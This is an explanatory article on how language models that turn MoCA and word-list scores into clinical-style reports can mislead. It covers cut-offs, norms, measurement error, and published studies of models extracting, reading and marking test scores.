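# Safety Risks When Language Models Turn Cognitive Screening Scores into Diagnostic-Style Clinical Reports

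## Screening scores, diagnoses and the reports written from them

A cognitive screening test is a short set of tasks that helps clinicians find people whose memory or thinking should be assessed further. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a common one, takes about ten minutes and is scored out of 30. Word-list tests, in which a person learns a list of words and tries to recall them after a delay, take longer and mainly test memory.

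Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can turn cognitive screening scores into several paragraphs of clinical prose. The result often has the layout of a specialist's report, with findings, an impression, a level of risk and a recommendation. A diagnostic-style report is a text that interprets scores in the form of a clinical report, whether or not a clinician has examined the person. Such a report can repeat every score correctly and still mislead, because it can also include statements that the scores may not support, such as "she is impaired", "she is at high risk" or "this looks like Alzheimer's".

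### What the MoCA records

*The Montreal Cognitive Assessment, MoCA* (Nasreddine, Phillips and colleagues, 2005) introduced the one-page test for family doctors. The older Mini-Mental State Examination, also scored out of 30, was so easy that most people with mild impairment scored in its normal range. Nasreddine and colleagues chose harder tasks and revised them over five years of clinical use. They replaced five tasks that poorly distinguished patients from healthy people and gave more points to those that distinguished them best.

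| Ability | Tasks | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Recall five nouns after about five minutes | 5 |
| Visuospatial ability | Draw a clock (3), copy a cube (1) | 4 |
| Executive functions | Complete an alternating trail (1), list words with a given first letter (1), explain what two things have in common, twice (2) | 4 |
| Attention | Tap at a target (1), subtract sevens from 100 (3), repeat digits forwards (1) and backwards (1) | 6 |
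| Language | Name three animals (3), repeat two sentences (2) | 5 |
| Orientation | Give the date and the place | 6 |

In the memory task, the person learns five nouns over two unscored trials, then tries to recall them about five minutes later, earning one point for each word recalled. Other tasks have coarser scoring. *Agentic Cognitive Profiling* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hong Kong version, in which four or five correct subtractions earn three points, two or three earn two, and one earns one.

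The same total score can come from very different performances. One person may score 24 out of 30 after forgetting all five words and losing one point elsewhere. Another may get the same score after remembering every word but losing six points on drawing and attention, perhaps because of poor eyesight.

Nasreddine and colleagues set the MoCA cut-off at 26, so a score of 25 or below is a positive screen. People with 12 years of schooling or fewer tended to do worse, and they receive one extra point unless they already have 30. MoCA Cognition, the test's publisher, tells examiners to count those years from the end of kindergarten, and notes that some versions use a different correction or none. Researchers still disagree about where the cut-off should be.

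Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags at a given cut-off, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. In the 2005 study the MoCA flagged 90% of the patients with mild cognitive impairment and all of those with mild Alzheimer's disease, and it cleared 87% of the healthy volunteers. Those volunteers had no memory complaints and had scored normally on longer tests, so they were probably easier to clear than the mixture of people a family doctor sees. *Early Dementia Screening* (Panegyres, Berry and Burchell, 2016) gives a specificity of only 50% to 76% at the same cut-off.

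Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from people whose condition clinicians already know. Someone reading a report has only a score and wants to infer the condition, which also depends on the base rate, the share of people in the tested group who have the condition. In the 2005 study, about two-thirds of participants were memory-clinic patients. At a routine check-up, the share of people with the condition would normally be much smaller, so the same score would indicate a different probability of impairment.

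### What a word list adds

The Rey Auditory Verbal Learning Test samples memory more fully than a five-word list does, because it uses 15 unrelated words. *A Multimodal Dataset to Investigate Task-Evoked Negative BOLD Response and Neurodegeneration* describes the procedure. The person hears the list five times and recalls as many words as possible after each reading. They then hear a second list once and try to recall the first list again. After 20 to 30 minutes of other tasks, they try to recall it once more, which tests delayed recall. Finally, to test recognition, the examiner reads out 30 words, half of them new, and the person answers yes or no to each.

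The learning trials show how much the person took in, and delayed recall shows how much they can still recall later. Recognition helps explain why recall failed. If someone cannot recall a word but recognizes it on hearing it, clinicians commonly take this as a sign of a retrieval problem. Some tests include cued recall for the same purpose, in which the examiner gives a hint such as "one of them was a fruit".

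The Hong Kong list-learning test that Kang and colleagues used scores recognition by subtracting false alarms (saying yes to new words) from hits (saying yes to old ones). Someone who says yes to all 16 old words and all 16 new ones therefore scores zero, whereas counting hits alone would give them a perfect score.

*Release of cognitive and multimodal MRI data including real-world tasks* lists nine outcome measures for a full Rey test, including a score for each learning trial and the sum of those scores out of 75. A person who types "4 out of 15 on delayed recall" into a chatbot leaves most of these out. That score could come from someone who learned 13 words and forgot most of them, or from someone who never recalled more than five during the learning trials and forgot almost none. The second person has difficulty taking the words in, which could be due to attention or hearing.

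The meaning of a score also depends on which list the person learned. The Hong Kong test has 16 words in four categories, three learning trials, and recall after both ten and thirty minutes, so a 4 on it is not equivalent to a 4 on the Rey. To interpret either score, a clinician needs norms, which are the scores of a comparison group of similar age and schooling. The standardised score, or z-score, is how many standard deviations the person's score is above or below that group's mean.

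### Low score, impairment, dementia, disease

Diagnostic-style reports can slide between these four within a sentence, although each is a different kind of claim.

A low score means that, on that day and on those tasks, the person earned fewer points than the cut-off or than most of a comparison group. Fatigue, anxiety or taking the test in a second language can produce a low score. In *Analyzing large Alzheimer's disease cognitive datasets*, a guide for researchers without clinical training, Bellio, Oxtoby and colleagues (2020) point out that a poor memory score may come from weak attention or poor visual processing. They class the MoCA as a screening tool, which supports a clinical assessment but does not itself provide a diagnosis.

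Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a clinical judgement that a person's thinking has measurably declined, by more than age and education would explain, while everyday independence is largely intact. A single score cannot show decline because there is no earlier score to compare it with. Nasreddine and colleagues diagnosed their MCI group without using the MoCA. They required complaints of gradual memory loss over at least six months, from the patient or the family, as well as poor results on memory tests. Other abilities had to be generally preserved and daily life close to normal, and there could be no obvious medical, neurological or psychiatric explanation other than mild depression.

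Dementia is cognitive decline severe enough to interfere with everyday independence, whatever its cause. It differs from MCI in how much it affects daily life. According to Panegyres and colleagues, a person with MCI may be less efficient at paying bills or preparing meals but still manages, while a person with mild dementia has significant trouble at work or in usual activities. Screening scores for the two groups overlap. MoCA Cognition gives an average score of 22 for MCI, with a range of 19 to 25, and 16 for mild Alzheimer's disease, with a range of 11 to 21, so a person who scores 20 could belong to either group.

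The fourth claim names a cause. MCI and dementia are syndromes, or patterns of symptoms, that several brain diseases can produce, including Alzheimer's disease, vascular disease, Lewy body disease and frontotemporal degeneration. MoCA Cognition describes the test as detecting mild impairment "irrespective of etiology", meaning whatever the cause.

Specialists disagree about whether biomarkers (measurable traces of disease in blood, spinal fluid or brain scans) are enough to define Alzheimer's disease. *Revised Criteria for Diagnosis and Staging of Alzheimer's Disease* (Jack, 2025) presents the Alzheimer's Association's position that biology defines the disease, so a person can have it before any symptoms appear. *From clinical judgment to biology* explains that the rival International Working Group requires both positive biomarkers and symptoms that fit the disease, and regards people with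 biomarkers but normal thinking as only "at risk". Both definitions require biomarkers, so a memory score alone doesn't meet either one.

Some research groups identify the syndrome before considering its cause. In *The Cog‐Aging*, a 15-year study of older Brazilians, a panel including a geriatrician, a psychiatrist and a neuropsychologist first uses history, tests and daily function to decide whether a participant is unimpaired or has MCI or dementia. The panel does not see supporting data, such as fluid biomarkers and the result for a gene that affects Alzheimer's risk, until it has made that decision.

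### What a diagnosis needs beyond a score

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) puts the principle in four words in its toolkit for family doctors, UCSF's *The Assessment of Cognitive Complaints Toolkit for Alzheimer’s Disease (ACCT-AD) Overview*: "Detection is not diagnosis." Detection takes a few minutes. Diagnosis may take several visits. Atri, Dickerson and colleagues (2024), in *Alzheimer’s Association clinical practice guideline for the Diagnostic Evaluation*, divide the work into three steps: the overall level of impairment, the syndrome, and the likely cause. They tell clinicians not to interpret a brief cognitive test in isolation. Between them, the guideline and the review by Panegyres and colleagues call for the following:

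- A history of the symptoms: when they began, how fast they grew, and what else changed. Rapid decline is more typical of a metabolic disorder, a cancer or a prion disease.
- An account from someone who knows the person well. Patients may not notice their own decline, and a relative's view of someone's memory matches test results better than the patient's own complaints do.
- Everyday function, such as handling money, shopping and medicines. Without it nobody can tell MCI from dementia.
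- Mood. Depression can cause a decline in thinking.
- Medicines and alcohol. Opioids, benzodiazepines, antihistamines and some antidepressants can all impair thinking.
- A physical and neurological examination, including sight and hearing.
- Blood tests and a brain scan. The blood tests pick up thyroid trouble or a lack of vitamin B12, and the scan can reveal a stroke or a tumour.

For Alzheimer's disease, clinicians may add biomarkers to this assessment, though how often they need to is a matter of judgement. Atri and colleagues think that the clinical assessment, routine blood tests and a structural scan will give a clinician high confidence in the diagnosis for most people with typical Alzheimer's dementia. A biological definition of the disease makes biomarkers central, but they do not replace the rest of the diagnostic work. *Noninvasive diagnosis of Alzheimer’s disease*, a 2026 review,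 describes using biomarkers to identify the disease process, and interview, testing and function to establish whether that process plausibly explains the person's difficulties.

### From typed scores to a finished report

A language model writes by repeatedly adding a likely next word, or part of a word. Given an age, a few scores and a request for a clinical report, it is likely to produce headings, a severity term and an impression, because clinical reports have them. It has no information about the person beyond what was typed. If the request contains no norms or cut-offs, the model fills them in from its training, or looks them up if it has a search tool. Patients and relatives may ask for a report because they have received a letter with a score but no explanation. Clinicians may ask to save time on notes. *MoCA Documentation*, published by BastionGPT, the vendor of an AI assistant for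 clinicians, covers score interpretation and includes a sample note. Screening apps can also request a report automatically after a test. *Clinical implementation of digital cognitive assessments* (Tariot, Gitelman and Govia, 2026) describes digital testing as an emerging way to widen access in primary care.

Kang and colleagues built a system that scores transcripts of spoken MoCA tasks and of the Hong Kong word list, compares the results with norms, and passes them to a model that writes the report. The system uses Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. The researchers gave the report-writing model severity bands, under which a z-score between −1.5 and −2.0 on the word list meant moderate impairment. They also told it that Alzheimer's disease impairs memory for events before other abilities, and gave it four risk levels to choose from, ranging from LOW to VERY HIGH.

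One of the printed reports concerns a person who recalled two words after ten minutes and one after thirty. It rates memory as "moderate impairment", describes the pattern as typical of early Alzheimer's, and ends with a HIGH risk level, a high probability of the disease, and a recommendation for imaging and clinical evaluation. The model's instructions contained the severity term, the risk scale and the link to Alzheimer's. Kang and colleagues measured how well the system scored the tasks and how well it predicted a yes-or-no label. The written reports appear as examples, so they cannot show how often such reports are wrong.

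Now take an invented case. A woman of 76 with ten years of schooling has a MoCA score of 24 out of 30. She recalled one of the five words on its memory task, and on a separate word list she recalled 4 of 15 after the delay. Someone types in these details and asks for a report. A model could return this, also invented:

> **Cognitive assessment report**
>
> Patient: female, 76 years, 10 years of education.
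>
> Results: MoCA 24/30, below the cut-off of 26. MoCA delayed recall 1/5. Word-list delayed recall 4/15.
>
> Impression: Mild cognitive impairment, mainly affecting memory.
>
> Risk level: HIGH risk of progression to dementia.
>
> Interpretation: The marked weakness in delayed recall is consistent with early Alzheimer's disease.
>
> Recommendation: Evaluation by a neurologist, including brain imaging.

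The results match the input, but nobody recorded whether the 24 already includes the education point she gets for ten years of schooling. If it does not, her score is 25, which is still a positive screen.

"Mild cognitive impairment" is an impairment label, and using it assumes that the patient has declined and that her daily life is largely intact. The input contains no information about her earlier performance or her daily life, such as whether she pays her own bills, or about whether she takes sleeping tablets. The risk level is a claim about probability without a figure or a time span. "Consistent with early Alzheimer's disease" is a disease-suggestive interpretation because it names a disease without stating a diagnosis, and a worried reader may mistake it for a diagnosis.

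The report also interprets her delayed recall, a sub-score of the MoCA. Since December 2025, MoCA Cognition has not required certification for health professionals who use only the total score for screening or referral, but it still requires certification for those who interpret sub-scores or individual abilities.

The recommendation is easier to defend. Atri and colleagues warn clinicians not to attribute cognitive symptoms to normal ageing without an evaluation, and recalling one word out of five is enough reason to ask this woman and her family whether anything has changed.

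## Whether the numbers in the report are right

In the invented case, someone typed the woman's scores in correctly and the report repeated them, but scores often reach a report less directly. *Curation of Mini Mental State Examination (MMSE) Scores* reports that clinicians often write Mini-Mental scores into free-text notes in US veterans' records, with no dedicated field for them. *Extracting Cognitive SLUMS Scores from Unstructured National Veterans Clinical Notes with AI* (Ouyang, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with another screening test. Other scores exist only on scanned paper. In *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked at 1,204 patients aged 50 or over in their Texas health system who had a scanned Mini-Cog, a very short screening test, from 2025. Staff had entered the result in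 a structured field for only 0.5% of them.

A model may therefore have to find a score in a note, read it off a form or mark the person's answers before it can interpret anything. A mistake at that stage appears in the report as if it were a measured score.

### Finding a score in a patient's notes

*Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores* (Zhang, Jethani and colleagues, 2024), a large study of this step, tested the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's open model LLaMA-2, both now several generations old. The researchers started with 135,307 notes from New York University's hospitals that mentioned the Mini-Mental, the MoCA or the Clinical Dementia Rating, a scale for the severity of dementia. They kept notes from patients who had had a brain MRI, dropped those that mentioned only the MoCA, and randomly sampled 765 of the rest. Each model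 had to list every Mini-Mental score and Clinical Dementia Rating in a note, with its date.

An answer counted as accurate only if every score and date in the list was right. For the Mini-Mental, GPT-4's answers were accurate for 83% of notes and LLaMA-2's for 66%.

The models also made different kinds of errors. Among the 300 or so notes that two reviewers had read, GPT-4 invented a Mini-Mental score in 3 cases and LLaMA-2 in 27. GPT-4 more often mislabeled a real number. In 17 cases it reported another test's result as a Mini-Mental score, and in 19 it gave the wrong date. These errors are harder to catch than invented scores because anyone who searches the note for the number will find it. The Mini-Mental is easier than the MoCA, so a 24 on one does not mean the same as a 24 on the other. A wrong date can be as harmful, because a decline can look like an improvement if the report puts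 an old score after a recent one.

In the study by Zhang, Jethani and colleagues, GPT-4 sometimes reported scores that were not in the notes. By the study's own counts, it supplied a Mini-Mental score for 39 of the 115 notes that had none, and a Clinical Dementia Rating for 76 of the 608 notes that had none. Only 36% of the Clinical Dementia Ratings it returned were right. The study's "true negative rate" of 98.7% for the Mini-Mental gives too favourable an impression, because it is the share of GPT-4's empty answers that were correct (76 of 77) and doesn't measure how often GPT-4 supplied a score when the note had none.

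The answer key also favoured GPT-4, because the reviewers made it by correcting the mistakes they noticed in GPT-4's output. Any mistake they overlooked became part of the key. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias. It makes GPT-4's 83% more likely to be too high than too low, and it put LLaMA-2 at a disadvantage, since LLaMA-2 was scored against the same key.

Human records are also an imperfect standard. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (2026) tested a related task, in which a model filled in research forms from radiation oncology notes. The model matched the existing entries about 84% of the time. When people rechecked the test data, about 7.5% of the routine entries did not match the reviewed values.

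### Reading a scanned form

Hsu and colleagues published newer results for handwritten forms in November 2026. They gave scanned pages to GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, two of OpenAI's smaller models, and asked for every score on the page. They tested 95 pages of each type and measured accuracy as the average share of scores per page that a model got right. With one worked example in its instructions, GPT-5.4-mini reached 97.5% on the Mini-Mental, 94.7% on the Mini-Cog scoring page and 91.1% on the MoCA. When the same model instead interpreted the output of a conventional text-recognition program, accuracy on the MoCA was 26%.

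An accuracy of 91% still means that roughly one MoCA score in eleven was wrong or missing. Hsu and colleagues examined all 260 of GPT-5.4-mini's errors on the cognitive forms and assigned each a cause:

- In 90 cases the model misread a number.
- In 81 the trouble was an ambiguous clock drawing, such as one with two hands of the same length.
- In 36 the model supplied a number where the form had none.
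- Overwritten or crossed-out numbers caused 20 errors, illegible handwriting 13 and poor scans 8.

In one example, the model read a handwritten total of 16 as 10. On a MoCA, 16 is the average the publisher gives for mild Alzheimer's disease, and 10 is below the publisher's range for that group. Someone who had only the finished report would see nothing odd about a 10.

Hsu and colleagues also tried accepting a page only when both models agreed on every score, with a person handling the rest. The models agreed on only 37% of MoCA pages. Accuracy on those pages rose to 96.9%, and the remaining errors were mistakes both models made. Larger models may well read handwriting better, but Hsu and colleagues did not test one.

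### Marking a clock

Some systems also score the test themselves. Clock drawing is hard to score because the rater has to judge a picture. The person draws a clock face showing ten past eleven, and a rater using the Shulman scale scores it from 0 (unrecognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The MoCA includes the same task but gives one point each for the outline, the numbers and the hands.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, May 2026) reported how GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 597 drawings from a national study of older Americans, with about 100 drawings at each human-assigned score. The models received a written description of each score but no training on the drawings. For comparison, the researchers trained several image-recognition models on other drawings from the same study.

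GPT-5 did very well on a common summary measure, coming within one point of the human score for 92% of drawings, compared with 91% for the best trained model. But it tended to score the lowest-rated drawings too high and the highest-rated ones too low. Of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, GPT-5 gave 57 a score of 1. Of the 100 that people had scored 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5.

This is central tendency bias, the tendency to give marks too close to the middle of the scale. The worst drawings are marked slightly too high and the best slightly too low, so a report based on these marks would understate severe impairment and suggest a small problem in someone who has none. The bias does not show up in the within-one-point measure, which counts a 0 marked as 1, or a 5 marked as 4, as a success.

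Some of the drift is unavoidable, because a rater who gets a 0 or a 5 wrong can only err towards the middle. The comparison with the trained model is therefore more informative than the raw counts. Errors towards the middle made up 34% of GPT-5's ratings and 26% of the trained model's, a real but moderate difference.

The cause is less clear. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues think GPT-5 can recognize a perfect clock but avoids giving full marks, because it gave 26 drawings a 5 when people had scored them 4. They suggest that during training on people's preferences, models may have learned a human reluctance to use extreme ratings. A simpler explanation may be that GPT-5 was bad at telling the two scores apart, since it gave a 5 about as often to drawings that deserved a 4 as to drawings that deserved a 5.

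Changing the instructions helped only in part. When the researchers showed GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each score, it scored 52% of the top drawings correctly, up from 22%. Accuracy on the bottom drawings rose only from 35% to 41%. The researchers also removed the medical vocabulary, in case it was making the model cautious, and accuracy on the top drawings fell to 5%. The drift towards middle scores appeared again in a separate set of 386 drawings from Thailand.

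Whether these scoring errors change a screening result depends on the cut-off. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues treated a score of 3 or below as impaired, so marking a 5 as a 4, or a 0 as a 1, would not change who is flagged, but an error that crosses the cut-off would. Among drawings that people had scored 4 or 5, GPT-5 placed 81% above the cut-off, GPT-5.4 placed 45% there and Gemini 2.5 Pro 28%. GPT-5.4, the newer of the two OpenAI models, would have flagged more than half of the people whose clocks were good.

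### Marking spoken answers

The Hong Kong system that Kang and colleagues built scores six spoken MoCA tasks, worth 13 of the 30 points, and the two delayed recalls of the 16-word list. A language model interprets what the person said, for example by allowing for dialect and recognizing when someone has named the same animal twice. Fixed code, an ordinary program that gives the same result every time, then checks the answers against the expected words and does the counting. A second copy of the model compares the result with the transcript and can send it back up to three times.

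Kang and colleagues tested the system on 68 people and measured how often its score exactly matched the human one. They then removed each component in turn.

| Task | Full system | Without the second model's check | Without fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming pictures | 97.0% | 97.0% | 92.6% |
| Repeating digits | 98.5% | 98.5% | 77.3% |
| Subtracting sevens | 82.4% | 70.6% | 63.2% |
| Repeating sentences | 89.7% | 89.7% | 86.8% |
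| Listing animals | 98.5% | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| Explaining similarities | 82.3% | 64.7% | 67.6% |
| Word list after 10 minutes | 94.1% | 94.1% | 27.9% |
| Word list after 30 minutes | 92.6% | 92.6% | 23.5% |

Scoring without fixed code affected the word list most. The system got the number of recalled words right for only about a quarter of people, and it was off by more than two words on average. An error of that size can easily move someone into a different severity band, since the "moderate" band in this system is only half a standard deviation wide. The errors also reduced the system's accuracy at separating people labelled at risk of Alzheimer's from healthy volunteers, which fell from 82% to 69% when it applied its preset cut-offs.

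The second model's check made the most difference on answers that needed interpretation, but it did not fix every error. In one subtraction task, the first model listed answers, including 76, 69 and 62, that the person had never given. The second model flagged them, and the first model deleted them but did not go back to the transcript for the real answers it had missed, so those were left out of the score. Other disagreements were matters of judgement. When asked what a train and a bicycle have in common, one person said that both can move. The model accepted this answer, but the human assessor found it too general.

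Kang and colleagues used a small model and expect larger ones to make up less information. But people had transcribed the recordings by hand, so the transcripts had no speech-recognition errors.

*Automated MoCA scoring for Arabic speakers using hybrid AI* (Rabaya, Qarariya and colleagues, 2026) covered the whole MoCA and worked from the recordings themselves. Its 24 participants came from an elderly care facility in Palestine. A clinical psychologist marked each session as it happened, and the AI system later marked the same answers.

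They used fixed code for more of the scoring than Kang and colleagues did. Code scores the drawings, the trail task, the digits, the subtractions and the list of words beginning with a given letter. The language model, Qwen2.5-7B, scores picture naming, sentence repetition and similarities. For delayed recall, code matches the person's words against the five targets and the model adds a commentary. If the model returns a zero but the code has found matches, the system uses the code's count.

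The scores for delayed recall and orientation matched the psychologist's for all 24 people. That is encouraging, but with so few people the true error rate could still be around one in ten. The clock-drawing scores matched for only 17 of the 24. These were produced without a language model, by code that checked for a round enough outline, numbers spread around the dial and two hands. Fixed code is reliable at counting and matching words, but less reliable at judging a shaky drawing.

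The system put 20 of the 24 people in the same score band as the psychologist, and two of the four mismatches involved poor audio. Rabaya and colleagues call the bands "normal", "MCI" and "dementia", but they are ranges of the MoCA total, so the comparison tests the system's scoring, not its ability to diagnose. Five repeat runs gave identical results, but the researchers had switched off the randomness in the model's output, so any mistakes would have been repeated too.

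### Chatbots that take the test themselves

A better-known line of research tests the chatbots themselves, not the reports they write. BMJ Group's *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of cognitive decline* announced a 2024 study in which Roy Dayan, Benjamin Uliel and Gal Koplewitz gave the MoCA to five chatbots. ChatGPT 4o scored 26 out of 30, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 25, and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. All five did badly on drawing a clock and connecting a trail of numbers and letters. In *Screening cognitive assessments (MMSE, CDT, MoCA) of eight large language models*, Wysokiński and Galczak (2026) set out to test newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the same way.

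These scores do not measure how well a chatbot interprets a person's result. A chatbot with full marks could still misread a patient's form, because interpreting a score of 24 takes knowledge of cut-offs, schooling and the person's history, and the MoCA has no questions about those. The cut-off of 26 comes from a study of human patients and volunteers, so a chatbot that scores 25 does not have mild cognitive impairment in any medical sense.

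### One wrong denominator

In the invented case, the woman scored 24 on the MoCA, recalled one of its five words, and recalled 4 of 15 on the separate word list. The person typing might leave out the "of 15", or the model might lose it.

The model could mistake the 4 for her score on the MoCA's own recall task, which is out of 5. She lost six points on the MoCA, four on recall and two on other tasks. With a recall score of 4, she would appear to have lost only one point on recall and five on other tasks, so the report would describe nearly intact memory and trouble with attention, language or drawing. If the model also changed the total to match the wrong recall score, the total would rise from 24 to 27, and her positive screen would become negative.

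The model could also treat the list as having 12 words, the length of the Hopkins test's list. This could easily make her score look worse, even though 4 out of 12 is a larger fraction than 4 out of 15, because the model would compare her with people who learned a different list. In an invented example, women like her recall an average of 7 words from the longer list (standard deviation 3) and 9 from the shorter one (standard deviation 2.5). Her z-score would go from −1.0 to −2.0. If the report gives only "delayed recall: 4", her doctor would need the original test sheet to discover the error.

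## Impairment labels: when a low score counts as impairment

Suppose the numbers in the invented report are all correct. The woman is 76, had ten years of schooling and scored 24 on the MoCA, and the report says she has mild cognitive impairment. Anyone who accepts that label because of the score is accepting four things:

- Her score is below the threshold.
- The threshold is right for someone of her age and schooling.
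- The gap is too large to be a chance result of testing her on that particular day.
- She has declined, so she would once have scored higher.

The report supports only the first, by citing a cut-off of 26, and researchers have argued about that number for years.

### Where to put the cut-off

A score of 24 is a positive screen at the original cut-off of 26, but not at 23, the best-known alternative. The cut-off of 23 comes from *A re‐examination of Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) cutoff scores*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) done after reports of too many false positives at 26, particularly among older people and those with less schooling. *Meta-analysis of Montreal cognitive assessment diagnostic accuracy in amnestic mild cognitive impairment* found cut-offs from 17 to 27 in studies of MCI that mainly affects memory, with 24 the most common. At a cut-off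 of 24, her score could count as normal or abnormal, because some papers give the lowest normal score as the cut-off and others give the highest abnormal one.

A lower cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more cases. *Validation of the Russian Version of the MoCA Test* cites a Colombian study in which the MoCA, at a cut-off of 26, correctly identified 99% of people with impairment and 52% of healthy people. At a cut-off of 23, it correctly identified 89% and 79%. Among 100 people with impairment and 100 healthy people, the lower cut-off would produce 27 fewer false alarms and miss ten more people with impairment.

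The better cut-off depends on what a positive result leads to. Series and Burns (2025), in *Cognitive testing and the hazards of cut-offs*, argue that a screening test should miss as few people as possible, while a decision to prescribe treatment needs a test that rarely flags healthy people. The cut-off of 26 suits screening. In four studies they cite, it caught 94% to 100% of people with dementia but cleared only 50% to 60% of those without. That many false positives may be acceptable if a positive result means an appointment with a doctor. A report that prints "mild cognitive impairment" next to the score uses the same cut-off to support a much stronger claim.

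### Comparing her with people like her

The MoCA's only adjustment for background is one point for schooling. Series and Burns discuss Irish data from 5,802 people aged 50 and over, none with known dementia. Age accounted for an average difference of at least four points between age 50 and age 85 or older, and education accounted for well over one point.

Norms allow for both. The formula for the z-score is:

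z = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of the comparison group falls below a z-score of −1, about 7% below −1.5 and about 2% below −2.

*The Montreal Cognitive Assessment at the Framingham Heart Study* (Muller, Guan and colleagues, May 2026) gives MoCA norms from 2,637 people in a long-running American health study. The norms exclude anyone who reported two or more problems on an eight-item questionnaire about changes in thinking and daily life, and 17 people whom a review panel had judged possibly impaired. The remaining participants averaged 24.69, with a standard deviation of 3.03, so the average healthy participant would have screened positive at a cutoff of 26. Compared with this whole group, a score of 24 has a z-score of (24 − 24.69) / 3.03, or −0.23, which is close to average.

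These participants were 54 on average, much younger than the woman in the example. Results differ for subgroups nearer her age and for norms from other countries. *Validation of the Argentine version of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment Test (MOCA)* has figures for people in their seventies. Tsiakiri, Vadikolias and colleagues (2021), in *Influence of Social and Demographic Factors on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment*, tested healthy people over 50 in rural Greece.

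| Comparison group | People | Mean | Standard deviation | z-score of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham, under 40, college graduates | 151 | 26.28 | 2.41 | −0.95 |
| Framingham, 60 to 69, high school or less | 76 | 22.29 | 3.30 | +0.52 |
| Framingham, 70 and over, high school or less | 14 | 20.79 | 2.42 | +1.33 |
| Argentina, 70 to 79, under 12 years of schooling | 53 | 25.13 | 2.16 | −0.52 |
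| Rural Greece, over 50, all levels of schooling | 64 | 27.58 | 1.26 | −2.84 |

The same score of 24 is well above average in one group and almost three standard deviations below average in another. By age and education, the closest match for her is the Framingham participants over 70 with a high-school education or less, but there are only 14 of them. Muller and colleagues tested people during a health examination that lasted four to five hours, and they suggest that tiredness or fasting may have lowered some scores. Their questionnaire relied on self-report, so the healthy group may include people who had not noticed their own decline.

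The Greek figures are probably biased in the other direction. Tsiakiri and colleagues accepted healthy volunteers only if they scored above 26 on the Mini-Mental, which would have excluded many low scorers before anyone took the MoCA. In that sample, the original cut-off flagged 83% of people with MCI and cleared 97% of the healthy volunteers. The average for healthy women like her is probably between the Greek and Framingham figures, but that range is too wide to determine whether her score should be labelled as impairment.

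The appropriate cut-off also depends on language and culture. HealthDay's *Lower Cutoff Points for Montreal Cognitive Assessment Needed* (2024) describes a study by Marnina Stimmel and colleagues of 231 older primary care patients with cognitive concerns, most of them Hispanic or Black. The usual cut-offs were too high for these patients and produced many false positives. *Normative Data for the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) in Mexican Adults* cites further evidence that a cut-off of 26 is too high and that the extra point does not make up for differences in schooling.

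Word lists have no single well-known cut-off, so their interpretation depends even more on norms. With the same invented norms (a mean of 7 words and a standard deviation of 3), the woman's score of 4 out of 15 gives a z-score of −1.0. If a model compares her with younger adults who average 11 words with the same standard deviation, the z-score is −2.3. About 16% of the older group would score lower than she did, but only about 1% of the younger group would.

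Norms can also make a test miss people who are impaired. Series and Burns describe a Hong Kong study in which a single MoCA cut-off identified 92% of people with dementia. A rule based on norms, which required a score in the bottom 2% for the person's age and schooling, identified only 36%. Much of that difference is probably due to the rule's strictness, since only 2% of any comparison group scores that low. The choice of comparison group can also hide problems. *Regression-Based Normative Data for Independent and Cognitively Active Spanish Older Adults* argues that general-population norms may be too lenient for older people who are unusually mentally active.

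The same z-score can receive different labels. *Distinct effects of blood pressure parameters on Alzheimer's and vascular markers* classifies anything below −1.0 as "abnormal", so a z-score of −1.6 on a delayed recall test would be "abnormal". The Hong Kong system that Kang and colleagues built would label the same result "moderate impairment". A reader who sees "moderate" in one report and "mild" in another may conclude that the person has improved, even if the reports only use different labels for the same score.

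### Chance variation in a single test

People do not get the same score every time they take a test. Series and Burns list causes that include tiredness, anxiety, medication, distractions and the examiner's approach. A test's reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects lasting differences between them. It gives the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the chance error in one person's score:

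standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

With the Framingham standard deviation of 3.03 and an assumed reliability of 0.85, the standard error is about 1.2 points. The 95% interval around a score of 24, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 21.7 to 26.3, so the same woman could have scored 26 and passed on another day. If the reliability were 0.92, the interval would run from 22.3 to 25.7 and end just below the cut-off of 26. Her label in the report would therefore change from impaired to normal over a difference that the test can barely measure.

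The interval covers only random variation. Poor hearing or a nightly sedative would lower her score each time, so repeating the test would not reveal the problem. *Education Level and the Montreal Cognitive Assessment* (2022) notes that among older people whose thinking is intact, those with more depressive symptoms tend to have lower MoCA scores. A model that has only the score cannot distinguish these factors from impairment.

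### One low score among many

Reports often highlight a person's lowest score, as the invented report does with "marked weakness in delayed recall". The more scores a person has, the more likely at least one is low.

If a healthy person takes ten unrelated tests, each with a 5% chance of a low score, the chance of at least one low score is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If "low" means a z-score below −1, the chance rises to about 83%. Real test scores are correlated, so the true figures are lower but still substantial. In *Cognitive Impairment in Late-Life Depression*, 17.6% of healthy older people had at least one memory score at or below the 5th percentile, compared with 16.5% for executive tests and 9.5% for speed. *Considering the base rates of low performance in cognitively healthy older adults* warns that clinicians may mistake such results, especially low memory scores, for deterioration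 and wrongly diagnose MCI.

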